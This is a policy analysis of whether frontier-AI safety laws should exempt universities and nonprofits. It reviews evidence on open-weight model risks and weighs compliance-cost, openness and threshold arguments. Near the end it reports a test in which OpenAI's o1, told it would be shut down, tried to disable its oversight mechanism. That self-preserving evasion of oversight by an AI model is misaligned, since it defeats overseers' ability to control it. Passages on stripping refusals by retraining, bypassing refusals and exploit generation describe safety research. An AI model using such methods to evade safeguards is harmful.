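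On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version. It would set a federal minimum that would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Broadband Breakfast describes the bill's compute threshold but mentions no exemption for universities. If the final Act covered them, New York's exemption would matter much less, because Cornell or Columbia would owe the federal duties regardless of state law. If the Act exempted them, the result would depend on the kind of preemption. The July version could free a private university in California or Illinois from the state duties that the Act displaced. The November version would probably leave those duties in place, since a state law that covers universities is more protective than a federal law that exempts them. New York's universities would then be exempt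 from both state and federal duties.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what kind of AI legislation the party will pursue. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By then, New York's law and the first Illinois duties will have taken effect.

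## What evidence shows about the risks and benefits of openly released weights

Some of the evidence on open weights has changed since the Commerce Department received advice in 2024 against restricting them. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and researchers had found no safeguard that reliably survives determined retraining. There is much less evidence on whether open-weight models make a catastrophe more likely, and the best of it comes from outdated models.

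### What a developer gives up at release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake after launch. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights that August. People now download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot get those copies back.

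The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, and anyone running a downloaded copy can switch off the separate programs that filter requests. Further training can remove the safeguards inside the model, mainly its training to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The dispute over SB 1047 centred on this loss of control over copies and modified versions.

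Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The production of this material is a serious and well-documented harm, but it is not the kind of mass-casualty event that the state laws mean by catastrophic risk.

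A developer cannot take back weights once they are published, but can first give a small group access and watch how they use the model. This may reveal problems while the developer can still fix them, though a trial with selected users will not show what a determined attacker would do later.

### Distance from the frontier

How much the loss of control matters depends on what the model can do. Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score, found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the gap for each day by finding the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

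This test is lenient because the open model only had to outscore the older one in 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months. The true gap may be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models.

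The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the gap in hacking ability between leading open-weight models and the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. It also gave them longer simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

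GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from February, and about as well on the 32-step network attack as a model from the previous November. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few simulations, none with active defenders. It also warns against inferring the gap in other capabilities from hacking tests.

| Source of estimate | Date | Capability | Open-weight lag |
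|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, internal tests | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and concerns GLM-5.3, a successor to the model AISI tested. The gap may have widened after closed models improved sharply in the spring, or the two organisations' tests may differ.

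American tests had similar results. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

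Companies built all these models, but some took no more computing to train than a public project has already used. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, fewer than the public project Apertus. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, two points below GPT-5, a closed model released the previous August. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but calls that estimate speculative.

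A university might lack Moonshot's data and engineering experience, but compute alone would not stop it from publishing a model close to the frontier while staying below both the state and the EU systemic-risk thresholds.

### When closed models reach danger thresholds

The lag matters more once developers judge that their closed models are capable enough to need extra safeguards, as some did in 2025. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT Agent that July.

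Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it scores 143 on Epoch's general index. Two months later, China's Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model that scores 146. The difference is within the margin of error, and the index does not measure knowledge of weapons, so Qwen3 may have been much weaker in biology. But Anthropic's safeguards could only prevent misuse of its own model, and an attacker who needed general ability soon had an alternative without those safeguards.

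Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would reach the same ability between August and November. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will match those jumps. It treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

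A model that trails the frontier can still be useful to an attacker. When a software maker publishes a security fix, the fix can reveal the flaw before users have received the update. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker has to act before users receive the update, which may not require the newest model.

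### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most developers test an open model in the form they release. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported retraining it to be harmful before release to see how dangerous it could become.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. They compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help to create known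 biological threats.

Retraining removed almost all of the model's refusals without making it less capable, but making it more dangerous was harder. The retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks, by one point. On biology tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It did worse than o3 in the hacking competitions, and every model failed completely in the simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

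According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed these tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level. OpenAI then published the weights.

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. Yet the researchers retrained gpt-oss for harm without doing the same to rival open models, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Other choices may have made it look safer. The researchers used fairly little training data for the dangerous skills and gave the model simple software tools, and most of the biology tests used harmless substitutes for the tasks an attacker would face. The result applies only to a model from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

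Epoch estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train, about half the EU's systemic-risk threshold. No compute threshold would have required this test. A university might also struggle to pay for repeating it at full scale, since the attacker's assumed budget is comparable to the $2.75 million the Allen Institute says Olmo 3 cost.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Open release would be much easier to defend if developers could permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most attempts to do so come after the main training run, and they have held up poorly. Casper and colleagues find that even the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining when other researchers attack them, although the methods' inventors often report thousands. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, "unlearning" techniques tend to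 hide hazardous knowledge without erasing it, so a small amount of further training, even on unrelated material, can bring it back.

O'Brien and colleagues, at AISI and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, tried removing knowledge useful for biological weapons from the training data. They built a keyword filter to flag documents that might contain such knowledge, and in some versions a second program checked the flagged documents. The stricter version removed about 8% of the main training documents, many of them harmless. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

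The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as before on everything else. They withstood 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had managed. That attack was large by research standards, but it took only about 17 hours on two chips and would cost less than $70 at $2 per chip-hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined could have spent more than ten thousand times as much.

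Filtering also did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplied with a question, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard, added after training, helped, but no combination of safeguards held up when someone both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers point out that a person with such a search tool could also read the material directly, so the model might add little.

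Filtering training data works better for some dangers than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific field can produce fairly durable ignorance in a model, while removing a narrow topic or a behaviour such as toxicity does not. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets, but saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

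A newer paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), disputes the main result of *Deep Ignorance*. Two models can give the same answers but have differently arranged weights, and the arrangement affects how quickly each one learns. The paper reports that rearranging the unfiltered model's weights without changing its answers reproduces the filtered model's apparent resistance with little compute. If that is right, slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is missing, and filtering may add little or no protection against retraining.

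The dispute is about how quickly an attacker can restore the knowledge that filtering removes, so filtering may still be worthwhile to make the original model less dangerous. It needs so little computing that a noncommercial developer could do it.

Many current releases have few safeguards to remove. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, but AISI easily got past the refusals. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting.

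### A laboratory trial with novices

Benchmarks measure what a model knows, which may differ from what a person can do with its help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the latter directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on tasks that used harmless materials but together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

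The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, a difference easily explained by chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but this difference was also not statistically significant. The AI group got further through nearly every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

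The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that the models of that time turned novices into capable virologists, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and included no one who already had some expertise.

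All the AI models in the trial were closed, but their developers had switched off the safety filters, which made them more like open models. Open-weight models have since overtaken them, at least in general ability. OpenAI's o3, among the strongest available for most of the trial, scores 147 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 152. The trial is therefore only a rough guide to the models people could download at the start of 2026, and a poor guide to those they can download now. Hong and colleagues say the trial may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

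### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. The result can depend on which baseline a developer chooses. A strong open model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with an equally strong open model. The biology trial compared AI with the ordinary internet. OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with models people could already download, and found that on most biology tests another open model scored at or near the same level. Closed models are a less useful baseline because their developers can watch for misuse and block it.

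By this measure, a typical university model adds little risk. If a successor to Apertus came out a year behind the best commercial open models, an attacker would have little reason to choose it. But test scores may not capture everything, since models also differ, as Wallace and colleagues mention, in how easy they are to retrain and run and in how often they make things up.

A series of small marginal risks can add up to a large one. Suppose every developer regards a gain of two points on a test of dangerous skills as negligible. After ten releases, each two points better than the last, anyone can download a model that scores 20 points higher than before, even though no developer released what it considered a significant advance. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

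The risk added by an open release also changes as models improve. While every open model is too weak to help with an attack, releasing a slightly better one makes little difference. The first open model that can give serious help adds a great deal of risk, and its developer cannot undo the release. After that, another model of the same strength adds little risk, even though the overall danger is higher than before.

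A university that stays behind the leading companies is unlikely to be the first to publish such a model. This could change if companies stopped releasing their strongest weights, because an academic model might then be the best one available to download. A marginal-risk judgment in the university's favour could therefore be reversed a year later, even if its methods had not changed.

### Research that needs open weights

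Some safety research requires the weights, because researchers need a copy they can modify to alter a model's internal activity or see how far retraining can change it. *Deep Ignorance* lists ten earlier studies that tested safeguards by retraining open-weight language models with at least a billion parameters. AISI says that some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on access to weights. Researchers have also found weaknesses through the retraining services that closed developers sometimes offer, but the developer decides what such a service allows.

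Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, less than 1/400 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Much valuable safety research can therefore continue under any of the current laws without an exemption. Other questions need a stronger model, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as an open release that allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones.

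Publishing the weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models along with the training data, which makes it much easier for other researchers to test and dispute their result. Weights are more useful for this work when they come with data and code, so a fully open project such as Olmo may contribute more to research than a stronger model released only as weights.

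AISI also notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it to a task and rely on it not to change, which helps scientists repeat experiments. Open models can also be cheap to run, which helps attackers as much as researchers. One of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

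Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as criminals, who can change their tactics in a week. One incident is not enough to show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models.

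It is hard to say how many researchers benefit. gpt-oss-120b has three million monthly downloads, but that is the number of copies, not people, and it is not broken down by laboratories, businesses and hobbyists. Casper and colleagues note that it is difficult to weigh the drawbacks of open models against their benefits because their use is so dispersed.

### Noncommercial and commercial developers

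None of these studies compares how well noncommercial and commercial developers test their models or protect unreleased weights, or how often their models are involved in incidents. The tests of hacking ability and OpenAI's worst-case study cover models from companies. *Deep Ignorance* comes from a nonprofit and a government institute, but it tests a safeguard, not how such organizations behave as developers.

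The few relevant facts are too scattered to support a comparison. OpenAI's retraining test of gpt-oss was far more demanding than the Apertus team's manual check. However, most companies reported no such test, and Apertus may have been less dangerous than gpt-oss.

Developers can be difficult to classify as academic or commercial. Epoch credits GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from September 2025, to both the company Z.ai and Tsinghua University. Incident records for the two groups would also be hard to compare, because someone who misuses a downloaded model may have retrained or renamed it, and investigators may not be able to tell who originally developed it.

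## Arguments for and against exempting noncommercial developers

Supporters of exempting universities and nonprofits lack evidence that these developers build safer models than companies do, so they rely on arguments about money, openness, motives, competition and academic freedom. Opponents mainly answer that the risk depends on the model, whoever develops it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is relevant to both sides' arguments. Governor Newsom commissioned it after vetoing SB 1047, and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed that bill, was one of the three leaders of the working group that wrote it.

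### Costs without revenue

Some compliance costs are no lower for a small developer, which must still assess the model, write the documents and answer the regulator. A company can recover these costs from its customers, but a university has to take the money from research. The same duties are therefore a greater burden for a noncommercial developer, and may stop it from training a large model at all.

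The working group accepts the general principle that developers should have the resources to comply with a law's requirements. Caputo (2025) adds that compute-based rules help keep burdens on the big companies best able to bear them.

The weakness of the argument is that anyone training a frontier model already has a great deal of money or computing. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the rental price used earlier. The Commerce Department expected its proposed reporting rule to take each developer about 330 hours a year, which costs less than $50,000 at $150 an hour. Serious testing costs far more, but even $5 million would add under 4% to the cost of the run. A university whose computing comes as a grant of machine time has a stronger objection, because it cannot use that grant to pay a biosecurity expert.

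Even so, this argument is about ability to pay. The working group's examples of relief for small American employers depend on size, not on whether the employer seeks a profit. Businesses with less than $500,000 in revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping, and those with ten or fewer employees are exempt from some injury logs.

### Openness as a substitute for disclosure

The state laws mostly require disclosure, and a project like Olmo already publishes its weights, data and code, which is more than any of the statutes requires. One argument for an exemption is that making such a project also file a safety report would add work but no information. European legislators accepted a version of this argument when they exempted ordinary open-source models from two documentation duties.

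The working group found some support for it in a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency. Those that published their weights disclosed more on average, especially about how they built their models. But the group also insists that openness and transparency "are not the same". The state laws require large developers to explain how they assessed and reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Publishing the weights doesn't provide a risk assessment, which someone still has to carry out. The 14 developers averaged only 31% on risk mitigation.

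Open weights let outsiders assess a model's safety without asking permission, and nobody can ban them from using a downloaded copy. Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research on their closed models, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work. But outsiders can only start once the weights are public, when an alarming result comes too late to prevent the release. Full publication is therefore a good reason to exempt developers from duplicate paperwork, but not from assessing the model before release.

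### Freedom from commercial pressure

Companies competing for customers have a reason to cut testing short and to play down what they find. A developer with nothing to sell lacks that reason, so it needs less supervision. OpenAI (2015) gave a well-known statement of this view when it introduced itself as a nonprofit laboratory "free from financial obligations" and therefore better able to focus on doing good.

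Some historical evidence supports the first premise. The working group notes that tobacco companies privately confirmed the dangers of smoking while funding public doubt, and that ExxonMobil dismissed climate projections as speculative although its own researchers had modelled warming fairly accurately.

Noncommercial developers can also face pressure to cut corners. Academics compete to publish first and win grants, and governments that sponsor public models want results they can announce. The Swiss computing centre gave the Apertus team extra processors so that the team could meet a release date. Even a developer with no motive to cut corners may lack the staff to test its models. A noncommercial developer can also become commercial, as OpenAI did.

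### Concentration in a few firms

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a few large companies dominate the market for frontier models, so a flaw in one model could disrupt health care or finance, and those who control the models could use them for their own ends. Universities normally study whether a new technology is safe, but they lack the computing power to keep up. If safety duties discourage universities further, the market will become more concentrated.

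The analysts supported CalCompute, which would help academics train models while leaving their duties in place, but did not conclude that universities should be exempt. Taxpayers pay for a subsidy, whereas an exemption shifts risk onto whoever would be harmed in an accident.

An exemption for noncommercial developers would also leave out many of the alternatives to the leading firms. The strongest open-weight models come from companies, which would not qualify. Start-ups have much the same claim to relief as universities, and the committee added a revenue threshold to the bill to avoid overburdening them.

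### Academic freedom and the treatment of other research

Scholars should not need an official's permission to investigate a question or publish the answer. A licensing system lets an official refuse that permission, so legislators should keep research outside it. The EU's research exclusion likewise appeals to freedom of science. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that strict limits on possessing and using powerful models would pose serious risks to personal liberty, though they do not argue for an academic exemption.

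None of the three state laws requires a licence, however. A large private university would have to publish a safety framework of its own design, and could then release its model. Forced disclosure may raise First Amendment problems, but companies could make that argument too. The objection is stronger against EU law, since the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model. It would be strongest against the strictest system that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe but don't endorse, which includes operating licences, continuous inspections and staff security clearances modelled on those in nuclear power.

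American law on dangerous pathogens regulates research, although the argument depends on the premise that regulators normally leave research alone. Under the federal select agent rules, anyone who wants to keep a listed pathogen or toxin must generally register with the government, accept inspections and have staff with access pass a security check. The rules define covered entities to include academic institutions as well as companies. There are exceptions, for instance for diagnostic laboratories that find a listed agent in a patient's sample and for small amounts of some toxins, but universities get no general exception. The working group also notes that biosecurity rules govern internal research "regardless of public release status".

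Export controls look like a more favourable precedent for exempting noncommercial developers because they exclude the results of fundamental research, but this exclusion depends on whether the researchers intend to publish. It covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Company laboratories can qualify on the same terms, and a university can lose the exclusion if it lets a sponsor keep the results secret.

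So the premise is false for pathogens and only partly true for exports, and neither body of law exempts universities as such. It is harder to say which comparison fits AI better. Model weights are information, like a scientific paper, and cost almost nothing to copy. But someone who reads a paper on a virus still has months of skilled work to do, whereas a downloaded model can do some of the work itself. A model is therefore more like the virus if it is dangerous and more like the paper if it is harmless, so it helps to test a model before deciding how to treat it.

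### The model and its owner

If a company and a university train identical models, an attacker can do the same things with either. So if safety duties exist because of what a model can do, the owner's charitable status is no reason to lift them. Yoshua Bengio implied this when he defended SB 1047. The AI Alliance made a similar point from the opposing side when it complained that New York's legislators ignored model capabilities altogether.

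In the best reply, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangers do come from the owner. A developer may hire a saboteur, quietly remove an internal safeguard or fail to guard an algorithmic secret. It may also combine two models that are safe separately, such as a capable autonomous agent and a weaker model with non-public information about biological weapons. They therefore want lawmakers to regulate large developers rather than particular models. Their sample text covers any "individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

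This reply supports the idea that the owner matters, but it gives no reason to exempt nonprofits. A nonprofit that spent $1 billion would have the same duties as a company. Universities would not be covered for now because they spend too little. At the rental price used earlier, $1 billion would pay for about seven runs of 10^26 operations each.

### Releases nobody can undo, and weights somebody can steal

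Noncommercial developers usually publish their weights and cannot recall them afterward. Mistakes made before release are therefore permanent, which suggests that these developers should take more care beforehand. Bengio made this argument in 2024. The counterargument is that this reasoning applies equally to companies that publish their weights, and not at all to a nonprofit that keeps its model closed. It is a reason not to exempt open release, but it has little bearing on whether to exempt universities.

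California's legislators adjusted one requirement to suit open models. Under the committee's amendments, only developers who still controlled a model had to disclose whether they could shut it down. This is a sensible way to treat duties an open developer cannot perform, and it leaves the duties that come before release unchanged.

A separate concern, and the one behind the Commerce Department's 2025 export rule, is the theft of model weights. Universities share computers among many users and welcome visitors, so their weights might be easier to steal. This is plausible but remains conjecture. The working group could not establish whether even the leading companies use some basic protections, including systems for detecting insider threats, and a national supercomputing centre may be better guarded than a start-up.

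If a project plans to publish its model, theft matters mainly in the weeks between the end of training and release. It matters much more if the project decides not to publish because of tests during those weeks. An exempt university could then hold a model it considers too dangerous to release, with no duty under the frontier law to protect it from theft.

### OpenAI and the trouble with status

An exemption based on a developer's status assumes that the status will last, or at least that a regulator can tell when it has ended. OpenAI's history is a good test of that assumption. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with technology companies among its backers. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported a $1 billion commitment and a plan to make any advances public. OpenAI would have looked like an ideal candidate for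 an exemption because it appeared both noncommercial and open.

In 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The Decoder reports that Microsoft went on to invest more than $13 billion, and that OpenAI once planned to separate the business from the nonprofit completely. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, and in October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Fortune (2025) reports that the deal lifted long-standing limits on raising capital. When the deal closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation still appoints the company's whole board.

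How a hypothetical exemption would have treated OpenAI depends on its wording.

| Condition for the exemption | OpenAI in 2015 | OpenAI since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is a nonprofit | Exempt | Exempt only if the nonprofit trains the model itself |
| A nonprofit controls the developer | Exempt | Exempt |
| The developer publishes the model | Exempt | Exempt only for open models such as gpt-oss |
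| The developer has no for-profit affiliate | Exempt | Not exempt |

A legislator might word the exemption as in the second row to protect a university that trains models through a company it owns. But by OpenAI's account, its nonprofit has controlled the business throughout, so the same wording would have exempted one of the largest AI companies in the world, even while it sold products and took billions from investors. Taylor (2025) stresses in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit kept control after the restructuring.

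Careful drafting can deal with this case. The last condition in the table would have excluded OpenAI from the exemption starting in 2019, and the state laws already count an affiliate's revenue. OpenAI also did not choose its nonprofit form to escape frontier rules, since none existed in 2015, and an accredited university cannot become a company as easily.

It is harder to prevent a company from borrowing a university's exempt status, which it could do by paying the university to train a model and then licensing it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports that critics of SB 53 already worry that its thresholds encourage companies to arrange their affairs to stay below them. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to a similar worry about their own proposal by arguing that courts have long experience of looking through corporate structures, and that evasion would be obvious with so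 few companies at the frontier. That answer works for shell companies but less well for universities, because a sham collaboration can involve real professors and produce real papers, and so look much like a genuine one.

### The threshold dilemma

The most serious objection to an exemption comes from how the state laws are built.

1. The laws place no frontier duties on a developer whose models all took fewer than 10^26 operations, so exempting it changes nothing.
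2. Legislators chose 10^26 to pick out models that might contribute to a catastrophe. Exempting a developer above that line removes duties from just those models.
3. An exemption for noncommercial developers is therefore either useless or removes duties exactly where legislators expected danger.

In the EU the first premise is false, because the open-source exemption removes documentation duties for models well below the systemic-risk threshold. European legislators acted on the second premise by ending the exemption at that threshold. The dilemma fully applies only to a law like New York's, whose exemption has no compute ceiling and has so far had no frontier model to exempt.

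**Legal certainty.** One reply is that an exemption helps even developers who do not need it, because they no longer have to work out whether the rules cover them. Counting operations can be complicated. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing used to generate artificial training text, whether it should count part of a run twice after a crash, and what happens if a model keeps learning while people use it. Different states could give different answers. A university's lawyers might advise against a large run rather than resolve these questions, but with an exemption they would only need to show that the developer is a university.

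This argument has some merit, but less than it seems. K2-V2, the largest university run so far by estimated compute, used at most about one-twelfth of the state threshold, so counting crashed runs would not close the gap. Certainty matters more near the EU's lower threshold, but regulators can provide it there without exempting anyone above that threshold, for instance by ruling on a planned run in advance or by accepting honest estimates.

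An exemption also creates uncertainty about who qualifies. New York, for example, leaves the term "academic research" undefined, and lawyers who find it hard to count operations may find it no easier to decide what counts as research.

**Models behind the frontier.** A better reply disputes the second premise. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that nothing in the machine-learning literature identifies 10^26 as a dangerous amount of training. The threshold was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that a fixed threshold will also cover more and more models behind the frontier. A university that crossed it in 2028 would probably be behind the frontier too, so exempting it would not remove duties where the danger is greatest.

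I think there is no good answer to this as a criticism of fixed thresholds.

The fact that university models lag behind the frontier is a weaker argument for exempting universities than for moving the threshold for everyone, because a start-up that trained the same model would be just as far behind. The Institute for Law & AI, which prefers compute thresholds to tests based on the developer, wants legislators to make definitions quick and easy to update.

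A model behind the frontier is not necessarily safe, because training methods improve and the same amount of computing can produce a more capable model each year. As an illustration, if the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a university model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 would match one trained with 8 × 10^26 in 2025. It might trail the leading models of 2028 and still be more capable than the models legislators had in mind when they set the threshold.

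Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to dangerous models developed behind the frontier, and California's legislators didn't have one either. The July 2025 version of SB 53 told the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal if poorly resourced or lagging developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but barred the Attorney General from extending the law to those developers without new legislation.

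### Compute as a first filter

The working group offers a way out of the dilemma by concluding that compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. Crossing 10^26 operations would then be a reason to examine a model, not a finding that it is dangerous.

On this view, lighter rules for developers above the threshold can make sense once their models have been tested. A university that retrains its model as an attacker would, and finds that it gives no serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, has a fair claim to lighter treatment, as does a company with the same results. An exemption based on status comes too early because it removes the duty to test before anyone knows what the tests would show. Helping the public and policymakers understand these risks is arguably the main task of regulation for now,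 according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, and a blanket exemption would leave a gap in that understanding.

### Exemptions that end on release or transfer

Legislators could exempt a university while it trains and studies a model, then apply the full duties before it publishes the weights or hands them to a company. This would protect most academic work and put the burden at the step nobody can reverse. The EU's exclusion for research done before a model is placed on the market already works roughly like this.

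The transfer rule would need to be broader than the clause New York dropped, which applied only when a developer gave up all its rights. It would also need to cover licences and require the recipient to take on the duties that continue after the transfer.

Such an exemption would still leave two gaps, because weights need protection before release and some risks arise while a model is in internal use. The working group cites a test in which OpenAI's o1, led to believe it would be shut down, tried to disable its oversight mechanism 5% of the time. A university should therefore have to notify the regulator and secure its weights from the start, even if its other duties begin later.

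### Lighter duties

The state laws impose lighter requirements on developers with revenues of $500 million or less, but that test counts a university hospital's income even though it can't pay for AI safety. The working group similarly warns against general measures of a developer's size, because they can exclude a small company with an influential model, such as DeepSeek, and include a huge one that is only experimenting with AI.

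Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test avoids the second problem because it counts only money spent on AI. They also allow for combining a compute threshold with annual spending. California could keep its threshold of 10^26 operations and replace its revenue test with an AI spending test, which would treat a university the same whether or not it has a hospital. A spending test would need a rule for donated computing, because otherwise a project like Apertus would appear to have spent very little. It would also not cover a dangerous model that was cheap to develop, so the basic duties should not depend on spending.

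The working group suggests that a developer might earn an exemption from mandatory incident reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary of the results. This suits open developers, who can test beforehand but cannot monitor what happens afterward. The exemption would depend on what counts as enough testing, which nobody has settled. There is also little reason to excuse a university from reporting an incident it does hear about.

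The working group would get information on how people use open models from the sites that host them, which can count downloads when the developer cannot.

### Testing by a public institute

The working group also suggests that states could draw on federal AI institutes for standard risk evaluations. CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain already test open-weight models from companies. If such an institute tested a university's model before release, the university would not have to build its own testing team, and the public would get results from an evaluator with no stake in the release.

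This is the most promising of these designs because it addresses the complaint about cost while keeping the assessment. Its main risk is delay. If a university had to wait for the institute's approval to publish, the test would become the licence that defenders of academic freedom fear. It would help to set a fixed deadline and let the university publish if the institute had not finished by then.

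Deciding what should follow a bad result is harder. If the university may publish anyway, the test serves only to inform the public of a danger that is about to become permanent. Preventing publication would require someone to have the power to stop it, and legislators would have to decide whether to grant that power over both universities and companies.
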